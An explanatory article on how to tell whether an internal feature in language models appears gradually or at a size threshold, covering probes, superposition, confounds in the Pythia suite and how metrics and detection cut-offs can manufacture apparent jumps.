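# How to tell whether a feature appears gradually or at a threshold as language models grow

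## What gradual and threshold emergence mean for a feature

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers often build the same design in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as a passage being in French or a name belonging to a certain person. Some features appear in the larger models of a design but not in the smaller ones. In gradual emergence, the strength of such a feature rises steadily over the sizes examined. In threshold emergence, it stays near zero up to some size and then rises sharply.

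Suppose a researcher looks for a feature that marks sarcastic text in two models of one family, one with 1 billion parameters (1B) and one with 7 billion (7B), and finds it only in the 7B model. The 1B model may lack the feature, or it may have a faint version that the tool missed. Testing two sizes isn't enough to tell which, and it isn't yet clear what should count as having the feature.

### Features and the tools that find them

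As a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The length of this list is the model's width, and the list is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Much of the field assumes that a feature is a direction in this space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write this assumption as a sum in which two active features contribute x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ to the activations, where x₁ and x₂ are the features' strengths and W₁ and W₂ are their directions.

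A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues' working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. This is a bigger problem when comparing models of different sizes, because the definition itself depends on what large models do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model, which at least doesn't prejudge the answer.

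A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict a label, here "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic". Researchers usually score it by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random sarcastic passage above a random non-sarcastic one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. They often add a detection gate, a cut-off that the score must pass before they declare the feature present. With a gate at 0.70, they would report the feature as absent from a 1B model that scores 0.68 and present in a 7B model that scores 0.72, although the scores differ by only 0.04.

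A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The researcher then works out what each entry responds to. A crosscoder does this for several models or layers at once. The method also works on very small models. Lee and colleagues cite early work on Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model from a family trained on the same data in several sizes. The features found in that model included one for words beginning with "w".

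To find out whether a model relies on a feature, researchers use ablation, which means removing the feature or some component of the model and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Ablation also helps them find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. Researchers can also ask all of these questions about checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, to compare the same model at different points in training instead of models of different sizes.

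### Four meanings of "present"

The weakest meaning is that the activations contain the information. If the activations still determine which words the model read, they also contain anything a reader could work out from those words, including sarcasm, so even the 1B model may well meet this standard.

A stricter meaning is that a linear probe can read the feature. The result then depends heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that tried to tell white stones from black reached only 62–75% accuracy, which would suggest that the model represented the board poorly. But probes that tried to tell "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99% at the fourth layer of the same model. Whose turn it is determines which colour is "mine", so the model did contain the information about colour, in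 a form the first probes couldn't use. Other features are not single directions. The survey cites work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, feature definition and dataset. A claim like "the 1B model lacks the feature" usually specifies only the model.

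"Present" can also mean that a dictionary isolates the feature in its own entry. A probe can detect a feature that a dictionary fails to isolate, because the probe is trained on labels for that one feature, while a sparse autoencoder has a limited number of entries and is trained to reconstruct the activations as well as possible. A rare or faint feature can end up spread over several entries because giving it its own would improve the reconstruction less than using that entry for something else.

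The last meaning is that the model uses the feature. A probe can't show this, since a readable property may have no effect on the output. The evidence has to come from intervening on the feature, by either ablating or strengthening it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it pushed the model's text towards the bridge.

Different signs of a feature need not appear at the same model size. In a hypothetical model family, information about sarcasm might be present at 70 million parameters, a probe might read it at 400 million, a dictionary might give it an entry at 1 billion, and ablating it might change the output only at 7 billion. Four researchers using four different tools would then report four different onsets, and all would be correct. Before drawing conclusions from a tool's failure to find a feature in a small model, it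 helps to run a positive control, which tests whether the tool can find a feature known to be in that model.

### Size as a dose

Comparing many model sizes, not just two, follows a logic familiar from epidemiology. Its best-known statement is in *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), an address on how to judge whether an observed association is causal. One of Hill's nine viewpoints is the "biological gradient", or dose-response curve. Lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking doctors a year, 0.57 of those who smoked 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15–24 and 2.27 at 25 or more. A critic who blames something other than tobacco has to find a factor that rises with the number of cigarettes smoked, and such a factor should be easy to spot.

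Hill wrote that none of his viewpoints, including the gradient, is required, so a cause that acts only above some threshold is still a cause. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, adds that the expected shape depends on the theory of how the cause works, and some theories predict no gradient. Inhaled corticosteroids presumably affect lung function in asthma patients, yet the research he cites found no dose-response relationship. He also gives an example of a clear gradient without causation.

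For a language model, the dose is size, or the amount of training when the comparison is across checkpoints. The response is a continuous measure of the feature's strength, such as a probe's AUROC, the length of the feature's direction, or the damage that ablation does. A pass-or-fail detection test is unsuitable because it discards the gradient researchers are looking for. The causal claim is that added capacity produces the feature or strengthens it. Researchers have an advantage over Hill because they assign the dose themselves. But a 7B model is usually both deeper and wider than a 1B model, so changing size changes several doses at once.

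If the sarcasm score climbs steadily through six model sizes, the probe is unlikely to be detecting just a quirk of the largest model. A jump at the last size is equally compatible with scale being the cause, but it leaves more alternatives to rule out, such as a measurement tool that works badly on small models. Höfler also warns that k dose levels (here, model sizes) involve k − 1 separate comparisons, and an error in any one of them can distort the inferred shape.

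### Skills that arrive one at a time

Whether to expect a feature to appear gradually or at a threshold depends on a theory of how models acquire features. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to explain why a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls smoothly with size while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. They propose that models learn basic units called "quanta", such as the ability to retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. A model learns each quantum completely or not at all, and a well-trained model learns them in order of usefulness.

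The smooth curve comes from how often each quantum helps. Suppose the k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), a power law. A model that has only the first n quanta has a higher loss on tokens that need the others, and summing those increases gives an excess loss proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C of them, so the excess loss falls as N^−α. The individual steps are too small to see in the average loss. With the α of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia models, the thousandth quantum helps with roughly one token in 22,000.

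They first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 add up to an odd or an even number, and the subtasks' frequencies follow a power law. As networks grew from 10 to 500 hidden neurons, average loss fell smoothly, but each subtask went from failed to solved at roughly a particular network size. So the mechanism can work, at least on data designed to suit it.

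The pattern is less clear-cut in real text. When Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters were tested on about 10 million tokens, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues call the abrupt tokens monogenic, meaning they depend on one quantum, and the others polygenic, meaning they depend on many. These categories make the theory easy to fit to the data, since nearly any smooth curve can pass as polygenic. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

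*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the hypothesis treats skills as independent contributions, and that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, often without getting interpretable skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) collects rival accounts of learning order, including a finding from checkpoints that networks learn component tasks before the composite tasks built on them. A feature might then not appear until the network has learned its prerequisites, however often the feature would be useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a version of the model in which parameters and unique data together limit how many skills a network can learn, so a feature too rare in a fixed dataset might be missing at every network size.

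### Features that share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues start from space instead of skills. Their toy model takes n features, squeezes them into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W holds one direction per feature, b is a set of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The length of a feature's direction, ‖Wᵢ‖, is about 1 if the model represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't.

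Representing a feature lowers the model's error on it, but once there are more features than dimensions, the directions overlap and each active feature produces a faint false signal on others. This interference adds little error when features are rarely active together. With five features and two dimensions, a model trained on features that are active all the time gives the two most important ones a dimension each and leaves out the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the model stores four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this sharing of dimensions superposition. A model can therefore leave a feature out, store it in superposition, or give it a dimension of its own.

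Elhage and colleagues studied a toy model with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance and the sparsity of both. They found that the best way to represent the features changes discontinuously, but added that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

That experiment kept the width fixed. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, varied the width in a version of the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 are active at a time. In narrow models the features split into two groups, one with lengths near zero and one with lengths of order 1. As width grew, the number of represented features rose continuously until all of them were represented. The width needed to represent them all grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active at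 a time. When some features are more frequent than others, the frequent ones tend to be represented first.

So in the superposition account the set of features grows gradually although each feature appears abruptly, much as in the quantization model, and in both theories the rare features come last. Neither theory, in its simple form, predicts that a single elementary feature will strengthen little by little from the smallest model upwards. In the quantization model, a quantum is complete once it is learned. In the superposition account, interference keeps falling after every feature is represented, roughly in inverse proportion to width, so a probe should read a feature more cleanly in wider models even though the feature's length jumped in much smaller ones.

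A steady rise from the smallest models up wouldn't refute either theory, though, because a feature like sarcasm is probably not elementary. Sarcasm tends to occur with exaggeration, certain phrases and certain kinds of website. A probe can score above 0.5 by detecting these, and its score can climb as larger models learn more of them, each in its own small step.

As evidence from language models, Guo and colleagues cite Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow models to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width of the predicted form, the narrow models' loss stopped falling at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features. This result concerns the overall loss and doesn't track any individual feature.

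Randomness in training complicates both accounts. In the uniform version of the toy model, all features are alike, so which ones a narrow model leaves out depends only on that randomness. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their Pythia curves. They had only one run per size, so a sharp drop on a single token could be noise, and checking would take several runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. A second 1B model trained from another seed might have the sarcasm feature after all.

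## The Pythia suite and what identical training data controls

To find out whether size produces a feature, researchers need models that differ in as little as possible besides size. Few released families come close, because developers tend to change the training data between sizes or keep it private. Pythia, built by the open-model research group EleutherAI, is an exception. It is a model-size suite, a set of models of different sizes that share data, data order and most of the training recipe. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI later added 14M and 31M models because alignment researchers wanted to study how sparse autoencoders scale, according to the project's README (reproduced by Ecosyste.ms).

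### One text in one order

Every model trains on the Pile, a public collection of English-language datasets, in the same order. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The full 143,000 steps cover about 300 billion tokens, slightly less than one pass through the Pile. EleutherAI also trained the eight original sizes on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. This version has only 207 billion tokens, so those models train on it for about one and a half passes.

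Each run has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step. The early checkpoints are closer together because the model changes quickly at the start, but they can still be too sparse. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed Pythia's readout, the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a score for each possible next token. It reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, and the only checkpoint in between is step 1,000.

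The models exist in two versions. In the original release (v0), the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches twice as large as the others. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, fell to zero in the two largest models but to a tenth of its peak in the rest. EleutherAI retrained all the models in 2023 to remove these differences and added the early checkpoints. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B*, benchmark performance does not differ between the versions. Step labels still cause confusion because "step1000" of the v0 410M model is its 500th step, relabelled so that the same label means the same number of training tokens across models.

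| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Peak learning rate (×10⁻⁴) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 10 | 21,300 |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 8 | 10 | 9,800 |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 10 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 6 | 1,800 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 3 | 740 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 3 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 2 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1.6 | 110 |
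| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1.2 | 43 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 1.2 | 25 |

Suppose the 6.9B model has a sarcasm feature and the 1B model doesn't. Both were trained on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The result therefore can't be explained by differences in how much sarcasm the training data contained, when it appeared in training, or how the words that signal it were split. If the models were unrelated, any of these differences could explain it.

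The fixed order also lets researchers rerun part of the training with a single change. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training for four model sizes, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. Gender stereotyping fell on their benchmarks, and they could attribute the drop to the pronouns because the rest of the text was identical.

However, the training data are less uniform than the model names suggest. Pythia Paths, a third-party note on the released files, reports that until late February 2026 the repositories labelled as the standard 14M and 31M models held models trained on the deduplicated Pile. EleutherAI now lists separate deduplicated repositories for both sizes, which fits that account. An older study that used these two as its smallest models may therefore have varied the training data along with the size.

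### What still changes with size

Pythia's peak learning rate falls more than eightfold from the 70M model to the 12B model. This is ordinary practice, since smaller models usually tolerate higher rates, but it can affect when a feature shows up. He and colleagues trained three 31M models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, setting the readout's learning rate to a quarter of its normal value in one, the normal value in another, and four times that value in the third. Early in training, a linear probe could find information in the activations that the model's outputs didn't yet reflect. Raising the readout's learning rate closed this gap sooner and hardly changed the final loss. The experiment doesn't match Pythia exactly, because Pythia varies the rate for the whole network, and He and colleagues trained each model only once. Still, if a feature appears in the outputs later in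 the 12B model than in the 70M model, the lower learning rate could be the reason.

Depth and width mostly rise together, and depth falls only once, from the 410M model to the 1B model. The 14M, 31M and 70M models are the best set for isolating width, since all three have six layers and the same learning rate. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, and the 1B and 1.4B models both have a width of 2,048. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, vary in size as well as number. Each head has 256 dimensions in the 1B model and 128 in the 1.4B model, so removing one head may not have a comparable effect in the two models.

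Parameter count can be a poor guide to when a change occurs in training. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, measured how well recent changes in Pythia's parameters predict the next ones. In part of the attention weights, this predictability collapsed at step 43,000 in the 14M model, 28,000 in the 31M, 20,000 in the 70M, 71,000 in the 160M and 25,000 in the 410M. In the 1.4B model, it had not collapsed for good by step 129,000. Anyone looking only at the three smallest models would have concluded that larger models make the transition earlier.

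A Pythia model's size can be counted with or without the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. These tables hold about 73% of the 70M model's parameters, which leaves 19 million for everything else. The 12B model is about 170 times as large as the 70M model with the tables included and about 600 times as large without them. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without them for most analyses. Leaving them out stretches the lower end of the horizontal axis, which changes how steep a rise looks there.

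The 6.9B and 12B configurations also lacked one setting, according to *Pythia Paths*, so these two models started from random parameters scaled differently from those of the smaller models. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) likewise treats the 6.9B model's initialisation as different from that of the 70M to 1B models. A jump between the 2.8B and 6.9B models could therefore result from initialisation rather than scale.

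The last column of the table, tokens per parameter, varies most. The 70M model was trained on 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model on 25, so the 70M model had far more training for its size. A suite that trains models of different sizes on the same text can't also hold training relative to size constant.

### Late trouble in the smallest models

Long training can make a small model worse. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured Pythia's loss on 50,000 tokens from the Pile. They found that loss rose late in training in models with up to 410M parameters, an effect they call saturation. The 160M model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the end of training.

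They attribute the rise in loss to a readout that is too narrow. The readout multiplies the last layer's activations by a matrix whose rank, the number of independent directions it can use, can't exceed the model's width. To test how much rank matters, they froze several pretrained models and trained new readouts of limited rank on top. Predictions got noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of model size. The 160M model has a width of 768 and the 410M model 1,024. In models of 160M parameters and below, the last-layer activations for different tokens also came to point in nearly the same direction, a change that began abruptly around the time the loss rose.

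A small model that gets worse late in training could produce a false threshold. Suppose a sarcasm probe on the last layer works well on the 160M model at step 70,000 and poorly at step 143,000. Researchers who tested only final checkpoints would find a weak feature at 160M and a strong one at 410M, and might conclude that the feature needs 410 million parameters. Testing the lowest-loss checkpoint as well would catch the mistake. Probing a middle layer might also help, since Godey and colleagues found the split between small and large models in the last layer.

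It is somewhat unclear which model sizes are affected. Wang and colleagues smoothed the public training logs and found that loss was lowest at about step 50,000 for the 70M model and step 76,000 for the 160M model, but the 410M model's loss was still falling slowly at the end of training.

Saturation may also be specific to Pythia. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained a 14M model in the style of OLMo, another open family, to match Pythia-14M in everything except how its layers work. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel on the same input, while in the OLMo version one feeds the next. The OLMo-style model's loss didn't rise late in training. Another version had a readout of very low effective rank and didn't deteriorate either, so low rank alone doesn't explain saturation.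 Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel layout but haven't shown that it is the cause. If they are right, Biderman and colleagues introduced a size effect by using the parallel layout at every size. They did this to keep the models comparable, although the usual advice was to avoid that layout below 6 billion parameters.

Small models also stabilize later in training. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compared each layer's activations with those at the last checkpoint, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. A fifth of the way through training, the 2.8B model averaged about 0.8 for its feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention, while the 70M and 160M models were at about 0.5. The representation around a feature may therefore still be changing at a small model's final checkpoint, and a probe or dictionary fitted at one checkpoint may fail at the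 next. But some of the measured change may come from saturation itself, because the last checkpoint of a saturated model is degraded, which makes it a poor reference.

The Pythia models also differ in the number format used for training. EleutherAI trained most of the suite partly in fp16, a 16-bit format with about three significant digits. The 1B model's loss spiked late in its fp16 run and never recovered, so EleutherAI released a version trained in bf16, which has a wider range but fewer digits. EleutherAI also noted in an older README that the faster attention code in the retrained suite seems to have changed the range of the outputs in some cases. A faint feature can be a small difference between large activations. Near 1,000, neighbouring fp16 values are 0.5 apart and neighbouring bf16 values are 4 apart, so a difference of 1 that fp16 preserves can vanish in bf16. A small model that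 stores sarcasm faintly is the most likely to lose it this way. Running the released model in 32-bit arithmetic avoids further rounding. Nobody seems to have measured how much the 1B model's different training format matters. Wang and colleagues left that model out of their size comparisons because of the format, its unusual depth and a defective checkpoint at step 116,000.

### Which checkpoints to compare

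The researcher also has to decide which checkpoints of the small and large models to compare. Comparing final checkpoints shows how the released models differ. In Pythia, this also compares models trained on the same number of tokens, as does comparing them at any earlier shared step. Matching training compute, roughly parameters times tokens, shows what each model size achieves with the same amount of computation. A larger Pythia model generally has lower loss at any given step, so matching loss shows whether size matters beyond improving prediction.

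The choice can change the shape of the curve completely. Biderman and colleagues gave the models multiplication problems, each with four worked examples, and compared accuracy on numbers common in the training data with accuracy on rare ones. The gap measures behaviour, not a feature, but the problem is the same. In percentage points, the gaps were:

| Models compared at | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
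|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion tokens (step 13,000) | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 300 billion tokens (final checkpoint) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |
| Compute of the full 1B run | not reached | 12.8 | about 34 | about 13 |

At step 13,000 the gap rises gently with size. At the final checkpoint it jumps between 1B and 2.8B, which looks like a threshold. The last row uses the same data to estimate the gap at equal compute. The 2.8B model reaches the 1B model's total compute by about step 50,000 and the 12B model does so by about step 12,000, and the measurements nearest those steps give a curve that rises and then falls. Some of this variation is noise. The 160M model's gap varied between 2.8 and 11.2 during training, so the difference between 12.6 and 13.2 at step 13,000 is not meaningful, but the difference between 66.0 and 12.8 is far too large to dismiss as noise.

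None of these curves is the correct one. The final checkpoints show a real difference between the 1B and 2.8B models after 300 billion tokens. But the two models were close at step 13,000, so this difference doesn't show that the 1B model lacks an ability the 2.8B model had from the start. The compute-matched row is also flawed, because the 1B model has finished lowering its learning rate while the 12B model's learning rate is still near its peak.

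Comparing models at equal loss would require a loss value for every checkpoint, and the weakest model would limit the range of losses that could be compared. The 70M model's smoothed training loss never falls below 2.83, while the 410M model's reaches 2.17, so only early checkpoints of the 410M model can be matched to the 70M model. Because of saturation, the 70M model can also have the same loss twice, once while improving and again while getting worse, which makes the match ambiguous.

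There is some reason to match models by progress. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters go through the same phases. Their predictions first resemble word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. Larger models move further away from the simplest statistics. If a feature belongs to a late phase, a small model might lack it because it never reaches that phase. Size would then appear to have a large effect when comparing final checkpoints but none when comparing models at equal loss.

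### Other open families in 2026

Newer open families offer better models but fewer clean comparisons across sizes. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes in four sizes from 1B to 32B with public data and checkpoints, but the larger models were trained on more tokens. Its successor, Olmo 3, comes in only two sizes, 7B and 32B. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 is a single 3B model. The LLM360 project releases checkpoints and data for its 7B Amber and 65B K2 models, but trained them separately on different data. All of these models work well for studies that follow a single model through training. He et al. used the 7B OLMo 2 model this way to check their Pythia result, and found that its readout also reorganised most in the first few per cent of training.

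DataDecide, also from the Allen Institute, is the nearest equivalent to Pythia. It covers 14 model sizes from 4M to 1B parameters, with 25 training datasets and three seeds (Pythia has extra seeds only up to 410M). Every model trains on about 100 tokens per parameter, which removes Pythia's extreme overtraining of small models but means that larger models train on more text. A feature that rose smoothly in both suites would be hard to attribute to either design. DataDecide stops at 1B, so it can't be used to check for a threshold like the one between 1B and 2.8B in the multiplication data.

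Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama come in a wide range of sizes, and researchers often use them because they are more capable, but the models within each family don't share a documented training recipe. Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models by cutting down a larger model and training the result partly to imitate larger ones, so a feature in the 1B model may be inherited and is weak evidence of what a model of that size would learn from text alone. Comparing models across families is harder still. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) probed Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B for signs that an answer was false and found different patterns over the course of the answer. The models are almost the same size but differ in architecture, training text and later instruction training, and the experiment couldn't determine which of these differences was responsible.

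## How a metric can turn a steady rise into a step

The Pythia models' gap in multiplication accuracy jumps between 1B and 2.8B at the final checkpoints, and part of that jump could come from the scoring. Accuracy counts a mostly correct answer as wrong, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, mostly in terms of what models can do rather than what they represent, but the same reasoning applies to probes.

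### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did far better.

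Some of these jumps span wide gaps in model size. DeepMind's Gopher family, for example, has no model between 7.1B and 280B parameters, so even a smooth rise over that range would look like a jump. An ability can also appear at different sizes in different model families. Google's PaLM 62B beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not.

Wei and colleagues also suspected that the metrics might explain the jumps. For six of the tasks, they looked at LaMDA's cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. On all six, the loss fell among small models whose scores were still at chance. But they didn't conclude that the jumps were artefacts. On the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also bent at the size where the score began to rise sharply. A jump also appeared under metrics that give partial credit,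 and several of the emergent tasks were multiple-choice, so they had no long answer that a model could get partly right.

### How exact match creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric was the main cause. Suppose an answer is k tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match counts only answers that are right throughout, so its expected value is pᵏ. For ten-token answers:

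| Chance that each token is right | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of right tokens | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9.7 |
| Exact match | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

The number of right tokens rises by less than half while exact match rises about 26-fold. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. This gives p = exp(−(N/c)^α) with α negative, so the probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly as N grows. A small test set makes the rise in exact match look more sudden. At p = 0.5, a model gets one ten-token answer in 1,024 completely right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

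"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make steady improvement look like a jump, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, showed smooth improvement with size. Additional test questions showed that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

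"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities there used one of two metrics: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This is weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most of the tasks use those metrics anyway. The paper tested this more directly by rescoring LaMDA on tasks where it had shown a jump. The jumps disappeared when the multiple-choice grade was replaced with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities.

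Researchers have created a jump on purpose by changing the metric. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

Their appendix also undercuts the partial-credit check by Wei and colleagues, because a metric that gives partial credit can still change sharply. BLEU, one of the metrics in that check, compares runs of one to four words with a reference text and falls to zero if no four-word run matches. In simulations, BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, both dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

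The derivation assumes that tokens in an answer are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. If a model's errors tend to fall in the same answers, exact match is higher than pᵏ and rises less steeply. Edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic, since an answer of 4999 instead of 5000 has every digit wrong but is off by only one. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes that the abilities "evaporate" and points to discontinuities that remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported jumps are artefacts, not that language models can't have emergent abilities.

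### The same effect in a probe

A detection gate works like the cut-off in the image experiment. Suppose a probe gives each passage a score, and the scores of sarcastic and non-sarcastic passages form two bell curves of equal width. Let d be the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. The difference between a random sarcastic passage's score and a random non-sarcastic one's then has mean d and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

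AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If d grows by 0.15 at each of six model sizes, a gate at 0.70 gives:

| Model size | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation d | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Gate at 0.70 | absent | absent | absent | absent | present | present |

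The feature strengthens by the same amount from each size to the next, but the gate classes it as absent at the first four sizes and present at the last two. Moving the gate to 0.60 would put the onset at the second size, and moving it to 0.75 would put it at the sixth. Fixing the gate before collecting the data stops researchers from choosing a convenient onset, but it doesn't remove the step. Cut-offs on crosscoder entries have the same problem.

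AUROC can also hide a jump, because it can't exceed 1. If d doubled from 3 to 6 between two models, AUROC would rise only from 0.98 to just under 1.00. Reporting d as well helps reveal the jump, although d becomes hard to estimate when the probe makes almost no errors.

### A phase transition at 0.80

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a threshold of this kind in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They looked for six internal states, including whether a model treats a question as a test and how expert it takes its audience to be. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but different framing, such as "Explain to a PhD researcher" and "Explain to a 5-year-old". They trained linear probes at every layer to tell the two framings apart and reported the best layer's accuracy. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

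Average accuracy across the six states was 0.63 in Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, 0.85 in the 14B model, and 1.00 in the 30B and 235B models. Li and colleagues call this a phase transition at about 10 billion parameters because accuracy was at least 0.80 for all six states in the 14B model. In the same paragraph, they write that the representations "emerge gradually and consolidate at a critical model capacity".

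Their data don't show which of these descriptions is right. They tested no models between 0.6B and 14B, a 23-fold gap that contains the supposed transition. The result also depends heavily on the cut-off. At 0.70, one state passes in the 0.6B model. At 0.80, all six pass in the 14B model, but one of them scores exactly 0.80, and with about 80 test prompts its margin of error is roughly 0.09 either way. At 0.90, no state passes until the 30B model.

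It's also unclear which measure of model size belongs on the horizontal axis. The 30B and 235B models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 billion and 22 billion parameters respectively. If we order the models by parameters used per token, their average accuracies are 0.63, 1.00, 0.85 and 1.00, so accuracy doesn't rise steadily. Total parameters may be the better measure of what a model can store, but a claim about "critical model capacity" is ambiguous without a definition of capacity.

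Li and colleagues also added the probes' directions to the activations to test whether this changed the model's behaviour. They count a state as steerable if its behaviour score moves by at least 0.10. Their summary lists 1, 2, 2 and 4 steerable states in the four Qwen models, but applying the same cut-off to the scores in their appendix gives 2, 3, 5 and 5. The summary counts suggest a jump at 235B, while the appendix scores suggest a rise that levels off at 30B.

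### Unequal tests and moving layers

Researchers sometimes replace a fixed cutoff with a significance test and count a feature as present if the probe does significantly better than chance. This can create an apparent threshold if the test is more likely to detect a real effect (has more power) in some models than in others. Suppose the feature is equally strong in a small and a large model, with a true probe accuracy of 0.60 in both, and the researcher keeps only questions the model answers correctly. That might leave 50 questions for the small model and 400 for the large one. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then detect the feature about a third of the time in the small model and 99% of the time in the large one.

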